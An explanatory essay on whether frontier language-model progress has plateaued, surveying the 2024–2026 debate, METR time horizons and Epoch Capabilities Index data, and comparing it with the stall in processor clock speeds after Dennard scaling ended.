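# Has frontier language-model progress plateaued, and does the CPU clock-speed analogy fit it?

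## What does it mean to say that language models have plateaued?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made such models famous, and a few companies now compete to build the best one. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. OpenAI makes the GPT series, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini and Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. Some developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The leading models perform similarly. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey, Anthropic's top model led its Chinese rivals by just 2.7 per cent in March 2026.

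Since late 2024, some observers have argued that language models have plateaued. They do not all mean the same thing, and some of their claims are compatible with very fast progress. Sorting the claims requires a rough understanding of how developers build and score models.

### How developers build and test a model

Pretraining comes first and has traditionally used most of the computing power. The developer has the model predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token more likely. The average error on text outside the training set is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. The result is a base model. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in a November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, that companies loved pretraining because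 it carried little risk. He said nobody had to choose the data, since the answer was "everything", and more data and computation reliably gave a better model.

Post-training covers all the training that follows. Some of it shapes the model's style, for example by adjusting its tone based on people's ratings of its answers. A growing part is reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets the model a problem, lets it take perhaps thousands of steps, grades the final solution, and uses that grade as the training signal for every step. Developers use this method to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI previewed the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. It opened a new area of spending, inference compute, which is the computation a model uses to answer a question rather than the computation used to train it.

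Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with answers that a grader can check. Once the best models score near the maximum, a benchmark no longer separates them, and researchers call it saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Solaiman et al., 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated, older ones more often than newer ones. Expert curation helped benchmarks resist saturation, but keeping the test data private did not. Scores may therefore level off only because a benchmark is saturated, even if models are still improving.

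Benchmark scores can also overstate a model's ability. Sutskever suspects that developers draw inspiration for their reinforcement-learning tasks from the benchmarks because they want good results on release day. He compares today's models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours. He expects that student to have a worse career than a gifted classmate who did nearly as well after practising for 100.

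### Four claims under one word

The plainest meaning of "plateau" is a halt, in which scores have stopped rising. A weaker claim is that progress has slowed, so scores still rise but by less each year than they used to. A third meaning is diminishing returns, where each additional unit of computing power or money brings less improvement than before. Scores can still rise as fast as ever in that case if those inputs grow fast enough to compensate. The last meaning is that the kind of progress has changed. Gains continue, perhaps at full speed, but newer models mostly do more reliably what older ones could already do some of the time.

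Testing that last claim requires a measure of reliability, meaning how consistently a model succeeds on tasks it can sometimes do. Researchers compare pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts does. In an invented example, a developer releases one model a year and gives each the same 100 problems, with ten attempts at every problem.

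| Year | Training cost ($ million) | Average score on one attempt (pass@1, %) | Problems solved at least once in ten attempts (pass@10, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 55 |
| 2 | 5 | 35 | 75 |
| 3 | 25 | 50 | 88 |
| 4 | 125 | 65 | 90 |
| 5 | 625 | 80 | 90 |

The single-attempt score (pass@1) has risen by 15 points every year, so by that measure progress has neither stopped nor slowed. Measured by failures, it has even accelerated, since they fell by 19 per cent in the first step and by 43 per cent in the last. Yet returns on spending have diminished sharply. The first 15 points cost an extra $4 million and the last 15 an extra $500 million. The gains have also changed in kind. Between years 1 and 3, pass@10 rose by 33 points as models began to solve problems that earlier ones had failed in all ten attempts. Between years 3 and 5 it rose by only 2 points, while pass@1 rose by 30, as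 before. Nearly all of the later gain therefore comes from more reliably solving problems that the year-3 model could already solve occasionally. The yearly 15-point rise must end by year 7, however good the model is, because the score cannot exceed 100.

In one sense, language models have always had diminishing returns. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published what the industry calls scaling laws, which describe how loss falls predictably as the model, the data and the computation grow. The relation is a power law, L = aC^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the computation, and a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in C cuts L by the same proportion (about 11 per cent if b is 0.05), so each successive cut of that size takes ten times as much computation as the one before. A critic who observes that the next improvement will need far more computation than the last is describing what the law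 predicts. The more interesting complaint is that results have fallen short of the curve, or that a lower loss no longer brings abilities that anyone wants.

People who think the gains have changed in kind often add that the field has had no recent paradigm-level breakthrough, meaning a new method or source of gains that changes the rate or kind of progress. Whether that is true depends on what counts as such a breakthrough. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists landmarks including the transformer (2017), the network design behind all these models; chatbots trained on human feedback (2022); and test-time compute (2024), another name for inference compute. If the 2024 entry counts, the newest paradigm was about two months old when the first wave of plateau reports appeared.

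### Who has made the claim, and who disagreed

That wave came in November 2024. Reuters' *OpenAI, others seek new path to smarter AI* (2024), which drew on a dozen scientists, researchers and investors, reported that laboratories had met delays with ever-bigger models and were turning to methods like o1's. Sutskever told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg then reported disappointing new models at three companies, in an article republished by NDTV as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*. These reports described diminishing returns, mostly in one stage of training. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted by Bloomberg, expected models to keep improving but questioned how fast.

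The claim broadened as it spread. By 26 November, in the Georgetown Law post *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, Sparks (2024) had moved from weaker returns on larger datasets to the possible end of explosive growth in AI. Siegler, in *The AI Wall*, was struck that the competitors all seemed to meet the same obstacle at once, but guessed that the plateau would be temporary.

The heads of the companies, who had money at stake, disagreed. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* collects the main replies. Sam Altman of OpenAI posted "There is no wall". Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a co-author of the 2020 scaling paper, said he had only induction to go on but would still bet on scaling. Noam Brown, who had worked on o1, gave a more concrete reason for confidence. He said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds over a hand had improved its play as much as making the model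 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a narrow game, and nobody should apply that ratio to language, but the example explains how someone could accept the reports about pretraining without being worried by them.

The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 revived the argument, because it disappointed many people who had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Wilkins, in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI*, described progress as slowing to a crawl. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, made the fullest case. He argued that after GPT-4, companies kept enlarging their models but saw smaller gains, so from autumn 2024 they turned to post-training, which improves a model at particular kinds of task. He compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. Newport's title raises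 the possibility that progress will halt, but he argued that gains had become smaller and narrower.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the scaling approach, argued instead in *GPT-5* that the model might be a moderate quantitative improvement but failed in the same ways as its predecessors, at chess, visual reasoning and sometimes counting. He defined hitting a wall as "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." This belongs with the claims about kind, except that Marcus did not think the models had become dependable either. He listed hallucinations, the confident statement of falsehoods, among the remaining faults. He also told Newport that he heard few companies say the models of 2025 were much more useful to them than those of 2024.

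In the same month, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, examined time-horizon estimates from METR, a research group in Berkeley. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a given success rate, here 50%. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, so progress was speeding up, at least in software work. He was still a little disappointed, because he had thought an eight-hour horizon conceivable by then and because training runs much larger than GPT-4's had not produced a very large jump. Much of the pessimism about GPT-5 similarly seems to reflect a shortfall against expectations more than against the trend.

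That November, Sutskever called the years from roughly 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was now back in an age of research. He thought that a hundred times more scale would make models different but would not transform everything, because they generalise far worse than people do. Readers took him to be announcing the end of progress, and he corrected them within days. An update to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) records that he expects present methods to keep delivering improvements without stalling, but that "something important" will still be missing. Others have cited Sutskever, the most eminent person on the plateau side of the argument, to support claims that progress has halted or stalled, but he rejects both.

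The statements made in 2026 are even harder to sort into two camps. In April Stanford HAI wrote that AI capability "is not plateauing. It is accelerating". Its evidence included a rise on one coding benchmark from 60 per cent to near 100 per cent of the human baseline in one year. Success on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, had risen from 12 to about 66 per cent. These large gains rule out a halt, but the two figures don't show acceleration without a comparison with earlier years. The same survey describes the leading models as nearly indistinguishable from one another and reports that the best of them scored 50.1 per cent on reading analogue clocks. That month Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called recent progress surprisingly slow, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. He was presenting GPT-5.5 to reporters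 and promising much larger improvements, so the remark was partly promotional.

By autumn some sceptics were disputing a different claim. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, disputes that AI systems which help to improve themselves will bring a sudden take-off, a claim one can doubt while accepting that progress is steady and rapid. In November the panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, a group of experts who report every five years, restated the argument about scaling. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, summarises their view: high-quality new data is running short, computation for frontier models costs too much, and the next phase is expected to rest on better algorithms, smaller models and more reasoning time. Yet the panel's twelve takeaways, which Smith (2026) reproduces in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*,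 end by calling the pace of the past five years unprecedented. These views are consistent, because the panel sees diminishing returns from scaling but no slowdown in overall progress.

Few of these statements came with a number and a date, so most are hard to test, but METR's series allows a rough check on some. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizons as 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Sparks thought rapid growth might end, but on this measure it did not. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI-safety group, predicted a plateau for the end of 2025 unless a new architecture came along. That did not happen either, since the February figure was double that of a model only two months older. Amodei's bet looks right about the pace of progress, but part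 of the gain came from reasoning and reinforcement learning, so the result only partly supports scaling as he had known it.

Lee acknowledges that the check has limits. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is too wide to show whether progress had accelerated, but even its lower end is above the estimate for GPT-5. METR's tasks are also self-contained and easy to verify, unlike much office work, so the series cannot show whether Marcus was right about usefulness to companies.

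### The comparison with processor clocks

Those who liken language models to processors would say that pretraining was to language models what clock speed was to computers. For decades, buyers could judge a new computer by its clock speed, and each generation ran old programs faster without anyone rewriting them. Clock speeds stopped rising around 2005 because heat made higher speeds impractical. Computers kept improving as engineers added cores and specialised circuits and programmers learned to use them, but programs no longer got an automatic speedup across the board each year. On this view, larger pretraining runs similarly made models better across the board, as with GPT-3 and then GPT-4, whereas developers now find their gains in reasoning time, reinforcement learning and better tools, and users get a model that does familiar jobs more dependably. *This is NOT the worst LLM you'll ever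 use*, by idiallo, draws a similar analogy with the top speed of cars. ElFadeel, on a personal page, uses the history of chips to support the other side, likening talk of failing scaling laws to past gloomy forecasts about Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years.

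## Why did processor clock speeds stop rising, and what kept improving?

Clock speeds stopped rising while Moore's law still held, although popular accounts often blame the stall on the end of Moore's law. Moore's law concerns only the number of transistors on a chip, the tiny switches that do its work. Gordon Moore proposed the law in 1965 and revised it in 1975 to a doubling every two years. Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes each second, so a 1 GHz processor completes a billion. A third trend, Dennard scaling, links the other two through heat. When engineers shrink transistors in the right way, each one uses so much less power that a given area of silicon gives off no more heat than before, even though it holds more transistors and they switch faster.

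When Dennard scaling ended around 2004, clock speeds stopped rising, but transistor counts kept growing. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt. That fits the years before 2004, but afterwards manufacturers could keep adding transistors because designers stopped raising clock speeds and learned to leave parts of the chip switched off.

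### How heat stopped the clock

Processors have traditionally used most of their power to switch transistors. Every switch charges or discharges a little capacitance, and the power this takes is P = αCV²f, where C is the capacitance of the chip's circuits, V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency and α is the fraction of the circuits that switch in an average cycle. Voltage affects power most because it is squared. Transistors also switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so voltage and frequency tend to fall together. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), the opening chapter of Hennessy and Patterson's standard textbook, gives an example in which both fall by 15 per cent and power falls to 0.85³, or about 61 per cent, of its old value.

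Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how shrinking a transistor affects its speed and power. If engineers divide every dimension and the voltage by k, capacitance falls to C/k and the transistor switches k times faster, so the clock can rise to kf. Power per transistor becomes α(C/k)(V/k)²(kf), which is the original power divided by k². The transistor's area also shrinks by k², so power per unit area is unchanged. The IBM team tested the theory by building transistors with k = 5. Once rescaled by five, their electrical characteristics closely matched those of the larger devices.

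From one manufacturing generation to the next, k is typically about 1.4, which doubles the number of transistors in a given area. The table shows the formula's results for one such step, relative to the previous generation.

| What changes in one generation (k = 1.4) | Power per transistor | Transistors per unit area | Power per unit area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage falls by k, clock rises by k | 0.51 | 1.96 | 1.00 |
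| Voltage stays the same, clock rises by k | 1.00 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Voltage and clock both stay the same | 0.71 | 1.96 | 1.40 |

Once the voltage could no longer fall, raising the clock speed at the old pace would have roughly doubled the heat per square millimetre with each generation, multiplying it by about 15 over four generations. Even at a fixed clock speed, heat per square millimetre still rises by 40 per cent per generation if all the transistors keep working.

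Supply voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, and a lower supply voltage requires a lower threshold. Below the threshold, some current still leaks through, falling exponentially as the gate voltage drops. The steepness of this decline depends on temperature, so making the transistor smaller doesn't help. At room temperature, each 60-millivolt cut in the threshold multiplies leakage by about ten in an ideal transistor, and a real one needs a somewhat larger cut for the same effect. Dennard and colleagues had listed this as the one area where their devices failed to scale, though in 1974 it worried them mainly for memory chips. By 2011, according to Hennessy and Patterson, designers were aiming to keep leakage to a quarter of a chip's power, but it reached half on some high-performance chips.

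Real chips had never followed the scaling rules exactly. The first microprocessor, Intel's 4004 of 1971, used about half a watt (González, 2018, *Trends in Processor Architecture*). Intel's 80386, from the mid-1980s, used about 2 watts, and the recent Xeon Platinum 8380 uses 270 watts. Power rose because more transistors were switching, and switching more often, which outweighed the savings from lower voltage and capacitance. Early chips ran so cool that this increase was manageable for a long time. According to Hennessy and Patterson, 270 watts from a chip about 2.5 centimetres across is near the limit of air cooling, although manufacturers have announced liquid-cooled chips of around 1,000 watts.

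Asterisk magazine instead attributes the stall to transistors that kept getting smaller but stopped getting faster. The turbo modes that Intel introduced in 2008 suggest that heat matters more. A processor in turbo mode runs above its standard clock speed until it gets too warm. One Xeon with a standard speed of 2.8 GHz can reach 5.1 GHz, so its transistors can switch at the higher rate as long as the chip stays cool enough. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) also names power as the principal reason for the stall. Circuit speed may still help explain why turbo speeds have risen so little. Signals take time to travel along a chip's wires, and that delay has improved much less than the transistors have.

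### Clock speeds from 1971 to 2022

The 4004 ran at 740 kHz, or 740,000 cycles a second. Hennessy and Patterson's chart of clock speeds in leading machines starts in 1978 with Digital's VAX-11/780, which ran at 5 MHz. A Sun workstation reached 16.7 MHz in 1986, a Digital Alpha chip 150 MHz in 1992, Intel's Pentium III 1 GHz in 2000, and a Pentium 4 Xeon 3.2 GHz by 2003. Part of this rise came from pipelining, which splits each instruction into stages, as on an assembly line, so that each stage fits into a shorter clock cycle. Hennessy (2019) notes in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing* that pipelines grew from five stages to 15 or more, and that Dennard scaling offset the extra energy this took.

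In 2001 IBM put two cores, or complete processors, on a single chip, the 1.3 GHz POWER4. Intel kept pursuing faster single cores until 2004, when it cancelled the planned successors to the Pentium 4 and joined other manufacturers in developing chips with several cores. Some later chips did have higher clock speeds, such as IBM's 4.7 GHz POWER6. But the leading Xeon that Hennessy and Patterson list for 2022 has a standard clock speed of 3.2 GHz, the same as the 2003 figure, and a turbo speed of 5.1 GHz. If clock speeds had kept growing at the earlier rate of almost 40 per cent a year, they would have reached about 1,900 GHz by 2022.

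Programmers also had to start writing software for several cores. Sutter (2005) said in *The Free Lunch Is Over* that this would be their biggest change since object-oriented programming, a way of organising code that spread through the industry in the 1990s. The free lunch was the automatic speedup that programs got from each new computer. Extra cores could not provide it, because a program written as one sequence of instructions uses only one core. ACM Queue observed at about the same time that mainstream software developers had been able to ignore parallel programming for 30 years.

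### How much single-processor performance slowed

Clock speed measures how often a processor takes a step, but users care more about how quickly it finishes a program. Hennessy and Patterson measure this with the SPEC integer benchmarks, a standard set of real programs that includes a compiler. The table shows growth rates for SPEC performance and for clock speed (excluding turbo speeds), with doubling times calculated from those rates.

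| Period | Clock speed (growth per year) | Single-processor performance (growth per year) | Years for performance to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | under 15% | about 25% | 3.1 |
| 1986–2003 | almost 40% | 52% | 1.7 |
| 2003–2011 | about 0% | 23% | 3.3 |
| 2011–2015 | about 0% | under 12% | over 6 |
| 2015–2022 | about 0% | 9% | 8.0 |

From 1986 to 2003, processor performance grew 52 per cent a year, mostly because clock speeds rose 40 per cent a year. The work done in each cycle grew only about 9 per cent a year. After clock speeds stopped rising, the annual rate of performance growth fell by more than half, but by 2022 performance was still about 15 times its 2003 level. At the old rate, it would have been nearly 3,000 times that level.

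The table's later rates probably overstate the growth in single-thread performance, which is the speed of one core on one sequence of instructions. Since 2007, the fastest benchmark results have come from compilers that automatically spread a program over several cores. Hennessy and Patterson don't say how much this raises the rates.

The textbook's estimate of recent performance growth has also changed between editions. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), the previous version of the chapter, put growth since 2015 at 3.5 per cent a year, which would double performance every 20 years. That figure was based on very few years of data, and the 2026 edition can draw on newer chips. Those chips also have turbo modes that run 30 to 80 per cent above the standard clock, compared with about 10 per cent through 2016, which may account for some of the revision. The newer figure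 is the better one, but it is still only about a sixth of the rate before 2003.

### More work per cycle, more cores and specialised chips

Designers had been increasing the work done per cycle long before clock speeds stopped rising. According to Hennessy, early microprocessors needed four to ten cycles for one instruction, while later ones can complete four or more instructions in a single cycle. They do this by finding instructions that don't depend on one another and running them at the same time. The hardware and the compiler handle this, so old programs benefit without being rewritten.

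The method is limited because programs often reach branches, where the next instruction depends on a result the processor has not yet computed. The processor guesses which instruction comes next and carries on. A chip with a 15-stage pipeline that starts four instructions per cycle has about 60 in progress at once, and about 15 of those are branches. To get all 15 right nine times out of ten, it must guess each one correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. When it guesses wrong, it throws away work it has already spent energy on. According to Hennessy, this approach stopped being the main source of speed in 2005.

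The power formula made adding cores attractive. Two cores that each run at 85 per cent of the original speed and voltage can together do 1.7 times the work for about 1.23 times the power. Running a single core at 1.7 times its original speed, with voltage rising in step, would take nearly five times the power. But the two cores achieve this gain only if a programmer can find enough work for both to do at once.

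Amdahl's law shows how much that restriction limits the speedup. If a fraction s of a program can run in parallel and the rest must run in sequence, N cores speed it up by 1/((1−s) + s/N). A program that takes 100 minutes on one core and is 90 per cent parallel would take 15.6 minutes on 16 cores, with 5.6 minutes for the parallel part and 10 for the sequential part. That is a speedup of 6.4. Doubling the cores to 32 raises it only to 7.8, and no number of cores could raise it past 10, because the sequential part would still take 10 minutes. Going past 10 would require a faster core or a program with less sequential work.

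This limit hardly affects some workloads. An online service that answers thousands of separate requests can give each one to a different core or machine, and Hennessy and Patterson describe warehouses of 50,000 servers built for such work. They treat Amdahl's law as one reason why growth fell below 12 per cent a year after 2011, but that figure is for single programs on single chips and doesn't cover those warehouses.

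Heat also limits the number of cores. Hennessy cites a 24-core Intel server chip that ran at 2.2 GHz within a 165-watt limit. One core alone could run at 3.4 GHz, but all 24 at that speed would have drawn 255 watts. He estimated that a future 64-core chip with a 180-watt limit could keep only 46 of its cores active. The transistors fit on the chip but cannot all run at once, which is the practical result of the last row in the table on heat. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon.

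Specialised chips do more with the same power by leaving out the circuitry that makes a processor general-purpose. According to Hennessy's slides, when a general-purpose processor carries out a multiplication instruction, 8 per cent of the energy goes to the multiplication itself and about 60 per cent to control, the work of managing the instruction. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, which the company began using in 2015 to run neural networks, uses far less energy on control. It has a grid of 65,536 small multipliers that pass numbers from neighbour to neighbour, so one fetch from memory can serve up to 256 calculations. Its clock runs at only 700 MHz, slower than a Pentium III from 2000, yet it can perform 92 trillion simple 8-bit operations a second. It is of little use for anything except the matrix arithmetic it was built for. Later versions handled more precise numbers, and their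 speed rose from 180 trillion operations a second in 2017 to 420 trillion in 2018.

### One task or many

Hennessy and Patterson also show that Intel processors have improved far more in peak throughput, the number of instructions they can complete each second, than in the time they take for one simple operation. Between 1982 and 2021 the time for one operation fell from 320 to 5 nanoseconds, a 64-fold improvement, while peak throughput rose about 45,000-fold. From 2010 to 2021 throughput rose by almost 80 per cent, but the time for one operation increased slightly, from 4 to 5 nanoseconds, because the newer chip has a lower standard clock speed. Turbo mode would reverse that loss for as long as the chip stayed cool.

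Graphics processors, which devote most of their area to parallel arithmetic, have gained more. Asterisk reports that their peak arithmetic speed has doubled about every two years. Other parts of the computer have improved more slowly. According to the same article, peak arithmetic speed grew 90,000-fold over 20 years, while the rate at which main memory can supply data grew 30-fold, so fast chips are often idle until data arrives.

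Moore's law eventually faltered too. Hennessy and Patterson calculate that a chip in 2022 would have had about 106 billion transistors if the old trend had continued. Apple's M2 had 20 billion, about a fifth of that but still 17 times as many as the leading Intel chip of 2010. Transistors used to get cheaper with each generation of chips, but according to Asterisk their price stopped falling in 2011, even though manufacturers have kept fitting more on each chip.

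Computers as a whole kept improving. An $800 phone now performs as well as the world's fastest computer of 2000, which cost more than $100 million. Standard clock speeds stopped rising at about 3 GHz, but single-thread performance kept rising at a much lower rate, and total computing kept growing through more cores, specialised circuits and larger numbers of machines. Users with thousands of independent tasks gained enormously after 2004, but those waiting for one long chain of dependent steps gained far less than the previous 20 years had led them to expect.

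## Do overall measures of capability show a slowdown?

The broadest measures of capability show no lasting slowdown up to late 2026, and on most of them the best models improved faster after 2024 than before. Researchers had to invent these measures because language models have no real equivalent of the SPEC programs that engineers use to compare processors. Frontier models keep getting close to the maximum score on tests with right and wrong answers, whereas a SPEC score has no maximum because a processor can always finish a program sooner.

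### How a maximum score creates a false plateau

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, was for years the best-known test of general knowledge in language models. It has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25 per cent. GPT-3 scored about 44 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in March 2023 and o1 scored about 92 per cent in late 2024. The score rose by about 42 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by only about 6 from GPT-4 to o1, which looks like a plateau on a chart.

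But GPT-4 was already within 14 points of the maximum score, and o1 gave about 40% fewer wrong answers than GPT-4. Gains on other measures were much larger over the same 21 months. METR's time horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4 to 39 minutes for o1, according to figures reproduced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

MMLU's real maximum is also below 100 per cent, because some of its questions have wrong answers in the key. This makes it hard to tell how much a model has improved near the top. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with the same problem on another benchmark by converting each raw score to (score − guessing rate)/(maximum − guessing rate). If 5 per cent of MMLU's questions were faulty, the maximum would be 95, and GPT-4's converted score would be about 88 per cent and o1's about 96 per cent. The odds of a correct answer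 would then have tripled between the two models, whereas the raw scores imply that they less than doubled.

When models saturate a test, researchers usually write a harder one, but then they can't compare new models with old ones. GPT-4 would fail nearly every question on a test hard enough to separate the models of 2026, and those models would get nearly everything right on the tests of 2023.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

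The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links old and new tests by giving each model a single score based on its results across many benchmarks. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In its basic form,

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test, and a is its discrimination, which determines how sharply scores rise as ability passes that difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets half the answers right. The ECI uses the formula to predict a model's score on a whole benchmark, while Epoch's separate mathematics index applies it to individual questions.

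In this invented example, both benchmarks have a = 0.1.

| Model | Ability (θ) | Score on easy benchmark (b = 120) | Score on hard benchmark (b = 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 73% | 12% |
| B | 150 | 95% | 50% |
| C | 170 | 99% | 88% |

B's ability is 20 points higher than A's, and it scores 22 percentage points higher on the easy benchmark and 38 higher on the hard one. C's ability is 20 points higher than B's, but it scores only 4 percentage points higher on the easy benchmark. Someone who looked only at that benchmark would conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

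Epoch cannot observe ability or difficulty directly. It has a table of scores with many gaps, and its software looks for the values of θ, a and b that together best reproduce the available scores. If A had taken only the easy benchmark and B only the hard one, their scores of 73 and 50 per cent would make A look better. Scores from other models that had taken both would show how much harder the hard benchmark was, and the fit would place B above A.

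The units of this scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving a. Epoch therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point on the index is a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

For this reason, a straight line on an ECI chart doesn't show that ability is growing linearly. In the example, each rise of 14 points multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^1.4, or about four. If a developer's models gained 14 points every year, θ would follow a straight line and the odds an exponential curve, although both would describe the same answers. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI works like a thermometer, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. He thinks we can usually use benchmarks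 to determine which of two models is better, but not by how much, so we can't use them to determine whether progress is accelerating or stalling.

Lewis's objection is weaker against evidence about whether progress has stopped completely. If it had, new models would no longer score higher than old ones on any scale that ranks models correctly. Claims that progress has sped up or slowed down also depend on an ECI point meaning roughly the same thing at 130 as at 160.

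### The ECI record from GPT-4 to November 2026

Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can move old scores by a few points, so scores from different editions should not be combined in one series. The scores below all come from the data Epoch used on 1 September 2026. Each model held the record when it came out. The last column gives the gain over the model in the row above, converted to a yearly rate.

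| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed | 3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 26 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 15 |

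Epoch fits one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the record-setting models without reasoning. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. The reasoning line also started higher, at nearly 5 points above the other on the day OpenAI previewed o1.

Reasoning models showed no sign of a slowdown up to June 2026. Progress was slightly faster after GPT-5 than between o1 and GPT-5, but the scores are too uncertain to read much into the difference. Shorter periods can mislead. The record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5 Pro that October, just when the debate about a plateau had revived, but then rose by almost 5 points before the end of the year. It paused again in the summer of 2026, when none of the models Epoch had scored by mid-August beat Claude Fable 5. By then the record was 2 points below the trend line, well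 within the range Epoch considered normal.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a dashboard that draws on Epoch's data, gives it a score of 174. Epoch's September trend, extended to that date, predicts about 168, with a 90 per cent range of roughly 164 to 174 for the next record. If the score is right, the model is at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the trend.

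It is too early to rely on the 174. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch's Hong (2026) says that two of the models tested top the ECI, apparently the two in the title. That supports a very high ranking but not the exact score. Globaia also gives GPT-4 a score of 122, compared with 126.2 in the September edition, so the two sets of scores may be on slightly different scales. Even if the score is right, a single model cannot show whether the trend has become steeper. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) points to faster progress at that company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

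### Epoch's test for acceleration

In one analysis, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 record scores among 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit joined the lines at 8 April 2024, where the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, or by a factor of 1.85 (90 per cent interval 1.3 to 3.1). When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, the two-line fit beat a single straight line in 80 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised extra parameters. Epoch did not compare the two-line fit with a smooth exponential curve.

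The April 2026 study compared many more curves and used four measures of capability. These were the ECI; METR's 50 per cent time horizon, on a logarithmic scale; Epoch's mathematics index, which combines several sets of competition and research problems; and scores on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. They are listed below from slowest to fastest implied growth, where y is the score, t is time, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data.

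| Curve | Formula | Could it show a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | No |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | y = a + bt, with different a and b for each | Yes |
| Straight line with at most one break | y = a + bt, with b free to change once | Yes |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t), c ≥ 0 | No |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct², c ≥ 0 | No |
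| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | No |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct), c > 0 | No |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | No |

A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch judged the curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, it used expanding-window cross-validation. It first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured how far the predictions missed the later scores. It then added the next data point, refitted the curves and repeated this until the data ran out. The main measure was the average error over the six months after each cutoff, a period Epoch had chosen in advance.

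More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch prepared the data in four ways. One used only record-setting models, another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two converted the records into daily series. The main conclusions held in all four. Epoch also checked the ranking of the curves by dropping observations to see whether a different curve came first. It describes this check as an approximate technique rather than a formal statistical test.

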